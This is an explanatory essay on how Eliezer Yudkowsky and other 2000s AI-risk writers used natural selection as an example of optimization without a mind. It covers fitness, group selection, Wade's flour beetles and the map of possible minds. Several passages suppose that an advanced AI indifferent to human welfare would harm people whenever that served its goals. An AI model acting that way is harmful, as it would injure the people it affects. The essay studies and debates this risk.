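# How AI Risk Writers of the 2000s Used Natural Selection as an Example of Optimization Without a Mind

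## Natural selection and the writers who used it as an example

Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs when heritable differences among its members affect how many offspring they leave. It has produced eyes, wings and brains without anyone planning them. In the 2000s, a small group of writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) made it their favourite example of optimization without a mind. The most prolific was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. Yudkowsky thought that people who imagine a powerful AI give it a human character without noticing, and so expect it to resent its makers or to grow kinder as it grows cleverer. Natural selection was a real example of a powerful design process that has no character.

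### How natural selection works

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), a near-book-length plan for a benevolent AI, explains selection with a story about blobs. Each blob is a drop of chemicals inside a membrane in a primordial sea. It absorbs nutrients, grows, and occasionally splits in two. Radiation then alters a molecule in one blob. Most such changes kill or sterilise the blob, but this one makes the membrane jerk whenever a certain reaction occurs, which pushes the blob about at random. Swimming uses energy, but it also takes the blob away from the crowd and into water where others have not used up the nutrients, so the blob splits more often. Its descendants inherit the jerking membrane, and swimmers soon outnumber the blobs that stay still.

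The story requires variation (some blobs swim), inheritance (swimmers produce swimmers) and a difference in the number of offspring (swimmers split more often). A blob that a current happens to carry to rich water also multiplies, but its descendants don't inherit that advantage, so the population's traits stay the same.

Some invented numbers show how small an advantage will do. Suppose that in each generation a swimmer leaves 1.1 descendants for every one that a sitter leaves, and that swimmers start as one blob in a thousand. The ratio of swimmers to sitters then grows by a factor of 1.1 per generation. After about 73 generations the two kinds are level, because 1.1 to the power of 73 is a little over 1,000. After as many generations again, fewer than one blob in a thousand still sits. (The sum leaves out chance, which wipes out most new mutations while they are rare, helpful ones included.)

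The altered gene and the original are two alleles, or alternative versions of the same gene. Fitness is the expected number of offspring of an organism or type, usually measured relative to others in its population, so the swimmers' fitness is 1.1 if the sitters' is 1. Because fitness is an expected number, a strong swimmer that dies in a volcanic vent and leaves no offspring still had high fitness. An allele reaches fixation when every member of the population carries it.

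An adaptation is a feature that exists because it helped ancestors reproduce. Yudkowsky gives the example of blobs that do best at 80 degrees Fahrenheit. In time, a mutant appears that changes direction when the water gets warmer than 83 degrees. Later mutations lower that threshold to 81 and make the blobs also change direction when the water gets colder than 72 degrees, and then 79. The blobs now behave as if they had a thermostat that someone had set to 80.

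An allele can spread by helping its bearer's relatives, which a count of the bearer's own offspring misses. *An Alien God* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the example of a gene that makes its bearer sacrifice one unit of resources so that a brother gains three. A full brother has a one-in-two chance of inheriting the same allele from the same parent. On average, 1.5 units therefore reach carriers of the allele for each unit lost, so it can spread even though its bearer is worse off. The British biologist William Hamilton stated the general rule in 1964. Such an allele spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is relatedness, *b* is the benefit to the relative and *c* is the cost to the giver, with benefit and cost measured in offspring. Inclusive genetic fitness is an organism's success in spreading its genes both through its own offspring and through its effects on relatives, with each effect weighted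 by relatedness.

Fixation also explains why members of a species are so alike in their complicated parts. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter on AI and global risk, gave the example of a piece of biological machinery that needs ten genes. If half the population carried each gene, only one organism in 1,024 would have all ten. Selection barely favors a gene that is useful only alongside nine others until those others are common, so complex machinery accumulates part by part, and each part must be close to universal before selection can favor the next. One robin may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. Even for the organs that differ between the sexes, most of the genes are present in every member of the species. Yudkowsky extended the point to minds, arguing that one person can predict another by imagining herself in his place because people share their emotional machinery,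 and that there is no such reason to trust this method for anything with a different origin.

### A term for both evolution and AI

Yudkowsky also used the blobs to ask when it becomes fair to speak of a goal. A blob that merely swims has none, since it swims into a crowd as readily as out of one. His test was whether something adjusts its behaviour to reach the same state from different starting points. He pictured a machine that runs across numbers and adds to them. An observer who sees it add 5 to 62 can infer little. If it then adds 4 to 63 and 2 to 65, the observer can guess that its goal is 67 and predict that it will add 3 to 64. A blob that turns away from heat barely passes the test. Yudkowsky suggested that the blobs' genetic information might pass it too, because a blob's line prospers whether a mutation gets it out of the crowd by swimming or by a streamlined shape. Different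 mutations lead to the same outcome, though no blob has that outcome as a goal.

In 2002 Yudkowsky had no good noun for what evolution and minds have in common. That September, on the SL4 mailing list, Gordon Worley advised against using the word "intelligence" for evolution at all. Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *Rationality, intelligence, evolution* with "work" and "nonaccidental success", terms meant to cover both a mind that finds truths and a physical process that reaches an end other than by luck. By May 2004 he had settled on "optimization process". In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a proposal for what a benevolent AI should aim at, Yudkowsky (2004) apologised for still writing "Artificial Intelligence" when "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate.

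The fullest definition is in the 2006 chapter, where Yudkowsky wrote that an optimization process "hits small targets in large search spaces to produce coherent real-world effects". In one of his examples, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky cannot predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive. Another example is a Toyota Corolla. Hardly any of the ways to arrange its atoms make a working car, so whatever produced it must have steered towards one of the few that do. Better cars are possible, so a thing can be optimized without being optimal. An optimization process is therefore anything that reliably produces outcomes that rank high by some criterion, whether or not it has a mind.

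Yudkowsky objected to the ordinary vocabulary because it implies a person. He thought that even asking first what an AI can do and then what it wants was useful but anthropomorphic, meaning that it involved expecting something that is not human to think, want or choose as a human would. He asked readers to picture a map of possible minds, with all humans in one tiny circle, all biological life in a slightly larger one, and every other possible mind in the rest. The map sits within a still larger space of optimization processes, which includes natural selection, outside the region of minds. Accepting that natural selection belongs in this space means accepting that design does not require a designer who thinks.

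The definition does not specify how small a target must be or who identifies it. The Corolla's designers had a vehicle in mind, whereas an observer infers the blobs' "target" from the survivors afterwards. Yudkowsky had acknowledged a similar problem in 2001, when he warned that treating evolution as purposeful sometimes gives wrong predictions. In those cases, he wrote, one has to fall back on plain cause and effect, meaning which ancestors lived and which mated.

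### Where the picture came from

The background to this example is an argument by William Paley, an English clergyman. In *Natural Theology* (1802), he imagined finding a watch on a heath (Yudkowsky moves it to a desert). Paley argued that the fit of the watch's parts shows it had a maker, and that living things, whose parts fit together even better, must have had one too. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin agreed that organisms look built for their way of life, but he explained this by small inherited differences that were kept or lost depending on which organisms reproduced.

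Someone who accepts Darwin's answer can still make a vaguer mistake and believe that selection works for the good of the species or of nature as a whole. The American biologist George Williams attacked this belief in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). He argued that anyone who called a trait an adaptation had to show how it had helped its bearers pass on their genes. *An Alien God* borrows his joke about people who suppose that rattlesnakes grow rattles for the benefit of passers-by. Yudkowsky later used the dispute over group selection, the idea that selection works through whole groups surviving or dying out, as his main historical example of biologists who expected evolution to produce benign results.

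Two popular writers had made the mindlessness of natural selection familiar long before anyone applied the idea to AI. The British biologist Richard Dawkins explained evolution at the level of genes in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), then answered Paley directly in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), where he stressed how much small improvements can achieve when each builds on the last. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), described natural selection as an algorithm, a series of steps that need no understanding to carry out, which is close to the later idea of an "optimization process".

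The reading list in *Creating Friendly AI* includes neither Dawkins nor Dennett. It recommends *The Adapted Mind* (1992), above all the long essay in it by Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology. Yudkowsky took from them the maxim that organisms are "adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers". An animal follows the routines that worked for its ancestors, without calculating how many descendants it will have. The 2006 chapter cites Tooby and Cosmides again, along with Williams. Dawkins and Dennett probably shaped this view of natural selection too, but the documented influences are Williams, Tooby and Cosmides.

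### The writings, 2001 to 2008

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, published on 15 June 2001, argued that a complex human adaptation will not appear in an AI's source code by itself. Its main example was selfishness. Evolution favoured self-centred goals, but a programmer does not have to give them to an AI. Yudkowsky answered the question of whether AI would have to evolve with "In a word, no", and added that evolution under human direction would apply quite different pressures from nature's. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field by Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), records that he later called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete. He still warned against reading evolved human traits into machines in his later work.

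Yudkowsky's draft chapter is dated 31 August 2006. It was published two years later, with the passages on optimization processes essentially unchanged, in Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press collection. Yudkowsky wrote that as of January 2006 he knew of no major works on the subject to cite, which may be one reason the chapter relies so heavily on biology. The chapter also compares natural selection to a way engineers might build AI. Natural selection keeps chance mutations that happen to work, and Yudkowsky feared that engineers might accumulate working algorithms in much the same way until they had an AI that none of them understood, while still believing it would be friendly.

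Yudkowsky then wrote about evolution on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. The archive at GreaterWrong (2007) lists 14 posts on the subject between 2 and 19 November 2007. The first was *An Alien God*, followed by "Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)" the next day, a post on the speed limit of selection the day after that, and "The Tragedy of Group Selectionism" on 7 November. *An Alien God* does not mention AI, and at least one early reader took it as a post about religion. *Evolution as God?* (2007), a reply published on another blog the day *An Alien God* appeared, asked where the matter and the laws of physics had come from. Yudkowsky made the connection to AI more openly the next year in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), where he credited the idea of an optimization process with showing him what had been wrong in his earlier thinking about the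 field.

Other writers used evolution differently. Nick Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, warned in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) that unchecked competition among future beings could eliminate much of what people value. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that selection corrects irrational behaviour only in situations that ancestors often met, whereas a self-improving machine could look for its own weaknesses in advance. Hanson treated evolution as data on growth, in a series that began with the slow enlargement of animal brains and continued through foraging, farming and industry. In late 2008, he and Yudkowsky argued about the speed of AI progress in an exchange of posts that they later published as a book.

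### Five separate lessons

Between them, these writers drew at least five lessons from natural selection:

- Something can produce intricate and powerful machinery without a mind, and without regard for anyone's welfare.
- People who study evolution, including the mistakes biologists made about it, become less likely to expect human behaviour from things that are not human.
- Natural selection is slow and cannot look ahead. Engineers can, so its pace is no guide to the pace of AI.
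- What a process selects for need not be what its products pursue. Yudkowsky, in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), pointed out that human brains, which exist because they spread genes, went on to invent condoms.
- If machines copy themselves with variations and compete for resources, selection will act on them too.

A reader can accept that evolution has no mind and still doubt that studying biology improves forecasts about computers. The claim about speed requires AI engineering to be unlike natural selection, but the claim about condoms matters for AI only if the two are alike in some way. A writer who relies on both claims therefore has to explain which features of natural selection also apply to AI engineering, and why. The writers disagreed about which features do. Perry Metzger (2004) argued on the SL4 list that competing machines could no more get rid of selection than of gravity. Yudkowsky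 answered that competition for limited resources was not enough, because selection also needed frequent deaths to free up those resources.

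## The view that evolution shows power without mind or kindness

Many people who accept Darwin still imagine evolution as a helpful spirit. In *Evolution As Alien God*, a short guide to his 2007 posts, Yudkowsky gave the example of people who think that rabbits mate in order to "propagate their species". Such people may agree that evolution has no mind but still picture one. Yudkowsky therefore suggested asking what sort of god evolution would be, judging by its works, if it were a god. He answered that it would be hugely powerful but also slow, stupid and indifferent, and compared it to Azathoth, the "blind idiot God" in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories.

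### The evidence from animals

*An Alien God* opens with the example of foxes and rabbits. A fox's jaws suit it to catching rabbits, and a rabbit's legs suit it to getting away, so a single designer of both would have been working against itself. Yudkowsky compared this to making a toaster oven with one part that gets electricity to the coils and another that tries to keep it from them. He joked that the evidence favoured many gods over one, a possibility that a character in David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* had already raised in 1779. His own explanation was that there are as many evolutions as there are breeding populations. Genes that help foxes catch rabbits spread among foxes, genes that help rabbits escape spread among rabbits, and nothing coordinates the two. This is good evidence against a single plan, but not by itself against a mind, since a crowd of rival designers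 would leave the same pattern.

The human retina is evidence that natural selection doesn't plan ahead. Its light-sensitive cells sit at the back, and the nerve fibres run across the front of them and leave through a hole, which causes the blind spot. Octopuses and squid, whose eyes evolved separately, have the fibres behind the cells. An engineer could turn the human retina round and reroute the nerves in a single redesign. Natural selection can't, because every intermediate stage has to work. A mutant with a reversed retina and the old wiring would be blind and leave few offspring, however good the finished redesign would have been.

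Yudkowsky exaggerated when he wrote that the human retina would look "simply stupid" to an engineer. The retina's layout has some compensations. It puts the light-sensitive cells against a tissue that nourishes them and recycles their pigment, and long supporting cells guide light through the nerve layers. But the blind spot is a defect, and it has persisted because no series of small changes, each improving the eye, leads to a retina without one.

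The other two examples concern kindness. Ichneumon wasps lay their eggs in or on caterpillars, and the larvae eat the caterpillars alive. Darwin wrote in 1860 that he could not persuade himself that a benevolent and all-powerful God had designed these wasps. Yudkowsky added that numbing the prey as well as paralysing it would put the wasp at very little disadvantage. However, nobody is sure that a caterpillar can suffer, and the sting may already numb it. *God's Utility Function* (Dawkins, 1995) discusses the digger wasp, which the French naturalist Jean Henri Fabre had watched stinging its prey in one nerve centre after another. This stops the prey moving and keeps the meat fresh, but Dawkins noted that no one knew whether it also stopped the pain.

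An elephant gets through six sets of molars in its life, and when the last set wears out it can starve. Yudkowsky thought that letting such an elephant die at once, or without pain, or with pleasant dreams would not reduce its reproductive success, because it was not going to have any more calves.

### Why a free kindness does not happen

Anyone asking a person to spare an elephant great suffering in its last weeks would expect to succeed easily, since agreeing would sacrifice nothing. Yudkowsky imagined someone starting to make this plea to evolution and then noticing the problem: "There's no one to argue with." A request can change an outcome only if something registers it and acts on it. Apart from chance, migration and mutation, only an allele's effect on reproduction changes how common it becomes. The elephant's pain in its last weeks has no such effect, so it makes no difference to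 which alleles spread.

Dawkins had made much the same argument about gazelles. A gene that tranquillised a gazelle just before a predator's killing bite would spread only if the tranquillising effect improved the gene's chances of reaching the next generation, and it is hard to see how it could. Dawkins concluded that genes "don't care about suffering, because they don't care about anything".

Suppose a wasp whose venom numbs its prey as well as paralysing it lays 99 eggs for every 100 laid by an ordinary wasp. The ratio of numbing wasps to ordinary ones then shrinks by 1 per cent per generation and halves about every 69 generations, no matter how much pain the venom prevents.

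If a merciful death had no effect at all on an elephant's reproduction, selection would neither help nor hinder it, and whether it evolved would depend on luck. A new mutation with no effect on reproduction still has a small chance of spreading to the whole population. In an idealised population of *N* animals, each with two copies of every gene, that chance is 1 in 2*N*, or 1 in 20,000 for 10,000 breeding elephants. A merciful death would probably need several such mutations, each spreading by luck, because the elephant's body would have to detect that it was past recovery and then shut off the pain. Meanwhile, new mutations would keep damaging the parts already in place, and selection would not remove the damaged copies.

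Yudkowsky is probably also wrong to put the reproductive disadvantage at zero. Old female elephants help to look after their daughters' calves, so dying early could reduce the number of their descendants that survive. A mechanism that shut an elephant down when it was merely hungry would be a much greater disadvantage. Neither correction implies that natural selection would ease the elephant's death.

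Natural selection is not hostile to animals, and it often improves their welfare when that welfare affects their reproduction. Mammals feed their young, for example, and pain teaches an animal to protect an injured leg. But selection does not favor welfare that has no effect on reproduction. Yudkowsky (2006) warned that selection is neither a friend nor an enemy, but that it won't "leave you alone" either.

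### How a mindless process becomes powerful

Natural selection matters as an example for AI largely because it is powerful. In *The Wonder of Evolution* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that it is remarkable because it designs anything at all, not because it designs well, which is the usual reason people admire it. If every complicated thing needed a cleverer designer, that designer would need one too, and the series would never end. A process that begins by accident and needs no designer ends the series. Yudkowsky described the first molecule that copied itself as a lucky accident and probably a very bad copier. Natural selection doesn't explain that molecule, because selection can't begin until something is already making copies.

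Yudkowsky then described how parts that are useless without one another can arise one at a time. Gene A is slightly useful by itself, so it spreads through the whole population. Gene B, which is useful only alongside A, can then spread too. A*, an altered version of A that works better but needs B, then replaces A, and now removing either gene breaks the mechanism. After a few more rounds, every part depends on several others, and someone who sees only the finished version may conclude that all the parts arrived together.

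Yudkowsky's real example was DNA and the ribosome, which reads genetic instructions to build proteins. Each seems pointless without the other. But RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, can both store information and fold into shapes that speed up reactions, so it could have done both jobs, though badly, before separate molecules took them over. Yudkowsky wrote that "we do know how it happened", which is too strong. The leading hypothesis is that early life was based on RNA, but biologists still don't know how the first self-copying molecule formed.

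One reader, Caledonian, thought Yudkowsky was underrating evolution and replied that people can't design anything as good, offering the brain as proof. Another reader answered that cameras already outdo eyes, since some work in much dimmer light and others detect radio waves or gamma rays. The argument about AI doesn't depend on who was right, because it requires only that a process with no intelligence can produce very powerful machinery, and the brain is enough to establish that. *A Primer On Risks From AI*, a later introduction to the subject, used the same fact to show that a physical process can produce things more capable than itself, which makes advanced AI look possible.

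### The map of possible minds

The 2006 chapter's map puts natural selection among the optimization processes but outside the region of minds. It also illustrates how little two AIs might have in common. Yudkowsky pointed out that organisms share old parts because later parts came to depend on them. Humans and fruit flies have many of the same homeotic genes, which control the embryo's body layout. A fly with a mutation in one of these genes can develop normally except that it has no head. ATP synthase, a molecular machine that cells use to store energy, is nearly the same in animals, plants and bacteria. Two AI designs need not share any such inheritance, so they might differ from each other more than a human differs from a petunia.

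Yudkowsky redrew the map in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), adding larger regions around the human dot for enhanced people and whatever they might grow into. He put natural selection, as it was when it began in some tidal pool, at the very bottom of the outer space. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) traced the idea of such a space to a 1984 paper by the philosopher Aaron Sloman.

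Phil Goetz, a reader of the 2008 post, agreed that the space of possible minds is very large but thought ATP synthase was a bad argument for it. He wrote that every English document contains the word "the", and that this doesn't make *Hamlet* more like an English restaurant menu than like a novel in another language. Another reader asked what counted as a mind, if the human brain did, natural selection didn't, and AIXI might or might not. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner with unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky's post doesn't give a test for what counts as a mind. The argument about kindness doesn't need one, because natural selection does nothing for the elephants whether or not it is called a mind.

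Yudkowsky's main advice was to avoid claims about what all minds do. He reasoned that if a mind can be specified in a trillion bits or less, there are about two to the power of a trillion possible minds, and any one of them could be the exception. A number that large doesn't rule out every universal claim. For example, no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually halt. But showing that every possible mind is kind would require a proof, and nobody has one.

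The same advice rules out the claim that every AI will be uncaring. Yudkowsky recognised this in the chapter, where he criticised people who infer what an AI will do solely from what it could do. Whether they conclude that a powerful AI will wipe out humanity or that it will cure diseases, they have left out the AI's motive.

### From possible to likely

The case from evolution can be put in six steps:

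1. Natural selection produced eyes, wings and brains, so it has great power to design.
2. It has no mind. Nothing in it represents a goal or compares plans.
3. It gives no weight to anyone's welfare, except where welfare affects reproduction.
4. So a process can have great power to design without having a mind or caring about anyone.
5. An advanced AI would also have great power to design.
6. So the power of an AI does not guarantee that it will care about anyone.

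This argument is sound, because natural selection is a counterexample to the belief that every powerful designer must care. But it shows only that power doesn't guarantee caring. Before AI, the only two well-understood sources of intricate design were natural selection, which cares about nobody, and people, who care about some things. Because the two differ in this way, they are a poor guide to whether a third would care.

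The example also doesn't test the belief, held by many optimists, that intelligence brings kindness, because natural selection has no intelligence. A clever poisoner is a more direct counterexample, though believers can reply that a still cleverer person would have known better. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who had once held the title of director of research at Yudkowsky's institute, suggested that enough real-world intelligence might tend to produce a sense of connection with the universe, and with it a reluctance to crush other beings. He was no more sure of this than of the opposite.

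Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, addressed the question without relying on evolution. They considered three ways in which greater intelligence might improve an AI's conduct: it might find kindness useful, acquire a lasting kind disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judged all three insufficient, or unlikely without deliberate design. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reported a talk in which Fox explained that the first is weak because the usefulness of kindness depends on others being able to watch, reward and punish, and people may be unable to do this to something far more capable than they are.

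The conclusion that an engineered AI will *probably* lack benevolence requires two more premises. The first is that an AI will give no weight to human welfare unless its makers succeed in building that in. The second is that they will probably fail, or not try. Goertzel, who complained that he had never seen the institute's argument laid out clearly, reconstructed the first premise as a claim about chance: a mind drawn at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans. He found this "reasonably plausible". But no one will build an AI by drawing at random. In 2012, a reader called stcredzero, commenting on a repost of the 2008 essay (MinibearRex 2012), asked about the much smaller set of AIs that people could actually discover or invent in the near future. The proportion of kind minds could be minute in the whole space but large in that set, or the reverse, and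 neither the map nor the elephant example shows which.

### Designers who can try to add care

The main objection to the analogy is that natural selection represents no goals and chooses nothing, whereas an AI has designers. This objection is strong because the elephant example depends on there being no one who could respond to a plea. Yudkowsky wrote that there is no advocate for the elephants "anywhere in the system", but an AI project has plenty of possible advocates. Its engineers can hear a complaint, recognise that a painless alternative would have no downside, and choose it for that reason alone.

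Yudkowsky can reply that an engineer's concern affects the AI's behaviour only if somebody knows how to build a system whose behaviour depends on it. That is why *Creating Friendly AI* treats benevolence as something to design, with its own architecture. In the 2006 chapter, he wrote that it is obvious why an alchemist wants gold rather than lead, but wanting it doesn't explain why a particular sequence of chemicals should turn lead into gold. Civil engineers, by contrast, choose a bridge design that they understand well enough to show that it will carry a given load. He thought AI builders could fall short of this standard either by misunderstanding their own code or by building exactly what they intended and finding that it was the wrong thing. A team that kept adding working algorithms without understanding the whole would be especially prone to the first mistake.

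Indifference is the default in the sense that care needs a cause. Natural selection supports this claim, because it is a powerful process that has run for billions of years without acquiring any concern for its products. "Default" can also mean what will probably happen even after people have done their best, and the example does not support that claim. Nobody has tried to build kindness into natural selection in the wild, so its history is not evidence of how hard it would be. Yudkowsky was pessimistic in 2006, but he thought it more likely that no one would get around to solving the problem in time than that it was impossible to solve. That is a forecast about how people will spend their effort, and natural selection is not evidence for or against it.

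Goertzel drew a more hopeful conclusion from similar doubts. He wanted researchers to build early systems such as "artificial toddlers" and household robots, study their ethics as well as their thinking, and develop a theory from the results. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) accepted that no method was likely to guarantee a friendly AI but argued that designers could still make one significantly more likely than not. Their position is compatible with everything in *An Alien God*. If a kind AI is possible and people are trying to build one, their chance of success depends on their methods, which have to be judged directly.

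The Belgian philosopher Maarten Boudry observed in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that humans and gorillas both owe their drives to natural selection, and asked why an AI with a different origin would want to dominate anyone. It might have no aims and just sit there. In a paper of the same name, Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that aliens would probably share some human vices, such as selfishness and a hunger for power, because they too would almost certainly have a competitive evolutionary past. An AI need not inherit those vices. This removes one reason to expect malice, but it is little protection against indifference, since a system can do harm without ill will, as the wasp larva does to the caterpillar. The possibility of an idle AI is not much comfort either, because people pay for systems that do things, and an active system that gives human welfare no weight will harm people whenever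 doing so serves its goal slightly better.

An AI may also differ in character from the process that produces it. In *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* (2008), Yudkowsky asked how "an unloving and mindless universe" could have produced minds capable of love. People who grieve for starving elephants are products of natural selection. An uncaring process can therefore produce caring minds, so using a mindless method to build an AI does not show that the AI will be heartless. *An Alien God* compares natural selection to a powerful AI, but when an argument about training methods compares it to whatever builds the AI, selection's lack of kindness implies much less about the AI.

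Yudkowsky later made a case for the danger of AI that did not depend on natural selection. Econlib (2016) summarizes it and includes replies by the economist Bryan Caplan. The case rests on three claims: that great intelligence can serve almost any goal, that many goals give an AI reason to do things people would regard as harmful, and that an AI could become far more capable very quickly. Caplan thought such rapid gains were implausible, and possible only in the sense that every scenario is. He wished that Yudkowsky had given a probability and a time frame.

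## The view that studying evolution guards against expecting human-like behaviour

Yudkowsky often recommended evolutionary biology to his friends as training in how to think. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007), he pointed out that physicists don't need to be taught to avoid treating electrons as people, because electrons do nothing that looks purposeful. Animals do, but often for purposes no person would have given them. Some biologists once predicted evolution's results by asking, in effect, what they would have done. Biologists now warn their students against this mistake. Yudkowsky thought the same training would help people reason about "other weird mindish processes that do not work like you do". The following month, in *Fake Fake Utility Functions*, he wrote that some familiarity with evolution would free readers from their human assumptions about nonhuman optimization processes.

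### Foxes that spare the rabbits

The British zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards set out the mistaken theory in *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962). Many animals seem to breed less than they could. Among red grouse, for example, birds that fail to win a territory usually don't breed that year. Wynne-Edwards thought such animals kept their numbers below the level that would exhaust their food. Tooby (2023), in *On The False Allure of Group Selection*, describes the supposed adaptations as sacrificing an individual's reproduction so that the local group would not outgrow its environment.

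Yudkowsky says the ecologists Warder Allee and J. L. Brereton also believed that predators would voluntarily limit their breeding to avoid running out of prey. He illustrates the idea with foxes and rabbits, but admits he had forgotten which species the biologists argued about.

Suppose an allele makes a fox raise two cubs where other foxes raise four. The rabbits that two more cubs would have eaten are left for all the nearby foxes, including those that raise four. The allele therefore becomes rarer within the group, even if the group eats better because of it. Supporters of group selection answered that foxes live in partly separate groups. A group whose foxes raise fewer cubs is less likely to starve, so it can send out more migrants and resettle land where faster-breeding groups have died out. Yudkowsky accepted that this could happen in principle, but thought the conditions were very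 hard to meet.

Williams had a simpler explanation for much of the evidence. A bird that lays eight small eggs, of which 30 per cent survive, raises 2.4 chicks on average. If it lays four bigger eggs and 75 per cent survive, it raises three. The smaller clutch leaves more offspring, even though it looks like restraint. Pinker (2012), in *The False Allure of Group Selection*, repeats Williams's remark that a fleet herd of deer is just a herd of fleet deer. If each deer runs fast to save itself, the speed of the herd needs no further explanation. Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, quotes Williams's rule that biologists should assume the simplest form of natural selection is enough to explain an adaptation unless the evidence clearly shows otherwise.

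### When restraint can spread

Yudkowsky gives the condition for restraint to spread as *C*/*B* < F_ST. *C* is the number of offspring a fox loses by practising restraint, and *B* is the total benefit to the foxes that share its hunting ground. F_ST measures how much the groups differ genetically. It is 0 if every group has the same mix of alleles and 1 if each group contains only one kind of fox. Yudkowsky describes it as the average relatedness between a fox and its neighbours, which makes the condition Hamilton's rule with F_ST in place of *r*.

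Rogers (1990) derived a closely related condition in *Group Selection by Selective Emigration*, and his steps show where it comes from. Let *p* be the share of restrained foxes in the whole population.

- Groups with more restrained foxes send out more migrants. This raises *p* by *b* × V_B per generation, where *b* is the advantage of an all-restrained group over an all-unrestrained one, and V_B is the variance in the share of restrained foxes between groups.
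- Within each group, restrained foxes leave fewer offspring. This lowers *p* by *c* × V_W, where *c* is their disadvantage and V_W is the variance within groups.
- The two variances add up to *p*(1 − *p*), and F_ST is V_B divided by that total.

Restraint spreads when the rise is larger than the fall, which happens when *c*/*b* < F_ST/(1 − F_ST).

Suppose that 60 per cent of the foxes are restrained in half the groups and 40 per cent in the other half. Then V_B is 0.01, V_W is 0.24 and F_ST is 0.04. Rogers's condition requires *b* to be more than 24 times *c*, and Yudkowsky's requires *B* to be more than 25 times *C*. The two conditions agree because *b* is the group's gain after subtracting the restrained fox's own loss, and *B* is the gain before subtracting it. If a fox has one fewer cub because of its restraint, the group must gain more than 25 cubs from the rabbits that cub would have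 eaten. A gain that large is hard to believe unless the alternative is a famine that kills nearly all the foxes.

Yudkowsky also cited a computer simulation in which altruism reduced an individual's fitness by 3 per cent, but a group made up entirely of altruists had twice the fitness of an entirely selfish one. Each group had 25 members, and migrants from other groups replaced 20 per cent of those that died. Under these conditions, altruists and selfish individuals both persisted. Selfishness took over completely when the groups had 50 members or when the loss of fitness rose to 6 per cent, and completely or nearly so when the benefit of altruism was halved. If the loss was above 10 per cent, altruism needed groups as small as about five.

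A rough calculation gives the same pattern. Small groups differ by chance, as small samples do. For groups that form at random, F_ST is about 1 divided by the group size, or 0.04 for groups of 25 and 0.02 for groups of 50. With a 3 per cent cost and a doubling of fitness, *C*/*B* is about 0.03, which is below F_ST for the smaller groups but not for the larger. Doubling the cost or halving the benefit raises *C*/*B* to 0.06, which is above F_ST for both.

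In *Group selection update*, a 2010 LessWrong post, Phil Goetz objected that no group ever dies out in models of this kind, so they leave out the process they are supposed to test. A commenter answered this objection by pointing out that selection between groups doesn't need extinctions, as long as some groups contribute more members to the next generation than others. Goetz's better objection was that the models assume each extra altruist adds the same amount to the group's success, which is often false. A Greek phalanx is formidable when every soldier holds the line, but may be nearly useless with a few gaps. *Simulation of group selection models*, a study in the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biology*, included models in which whole groups die out, and mapped the conditions under which altruism takes over, selfishness takes over or both persist.

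Yudkowsky thought observation had mattered more than mathematics in the end. Predators did not restrain their breeding, and populations of predators and prey crashed all the time.

### Wade's flour beetles

The American biologist Michael Wade created the conditions for group selection in a laboratory. For "Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium" (1976), he kept many small populations of red flour beetles, each founded by 16 adults. Every 37 days he counted the adults and started a new round. In one series he founded the next round from the populations with the most adults, and in another from those with the fewest. In a control series, he did not choose between populations, so selection acted only among the beetles within each one.

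*The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) reports that after nine rounds, the populations selected for large size averaged 178 adults and those selected for small size averaged 20. The controls had fallen from more than 200 adults to about 50. Selection within populations was therefore shrinking them anyway, and Wade's choice of large populations prevented most of the decline.

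Yudkowsky wrote that adult beetles selected for small populations had adapted to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae", rather than learning to restrain their breeding and live in peace. Wade listed cannibalism among the changes behind the difference in population size, and Goldsby and colleagues report that its rate was higher in the lines selected for small populations and lower in those selected for large ones.

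The part about female larvae has no clear source. Yudkowsky cites only the 1976 paper, whose abstract mentions cannibalism but not the victims' sex. Wade published a follow-up on the traits of the selected lines in 1979, but Yudkowsky doesn't cite it. A preference for female larvae would also be difficult to measure, because male and female larvae look alike and researchers usually sex flour beetles as pupae. Flinn and Campbell did find a sex difference among the cannibals. In *Effects of flour conditioning on cannibalism of T. castaneum eggs and pupae* (2012), they reported that adult females ate about seven eggs over four days and adult males about two. Someone may have confused the sex of the cannibals with that of their victims, but this is a guess, and the detail is best left out of the story.

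Yudkowsky's "No" is also too simple. The changes Wade listed included fecundity (the number of eggs beetles lay), development time and body weight, so some of the difference between the lines came from how the beetles bred. Laying fewer eggs need not be a sacrifice for the group, but it is closer to what Wynne-Edwards expected than Yudkowsky's account suggests. Wade also selected for few adults on day 37, however that came about, and not for avoiding famine.

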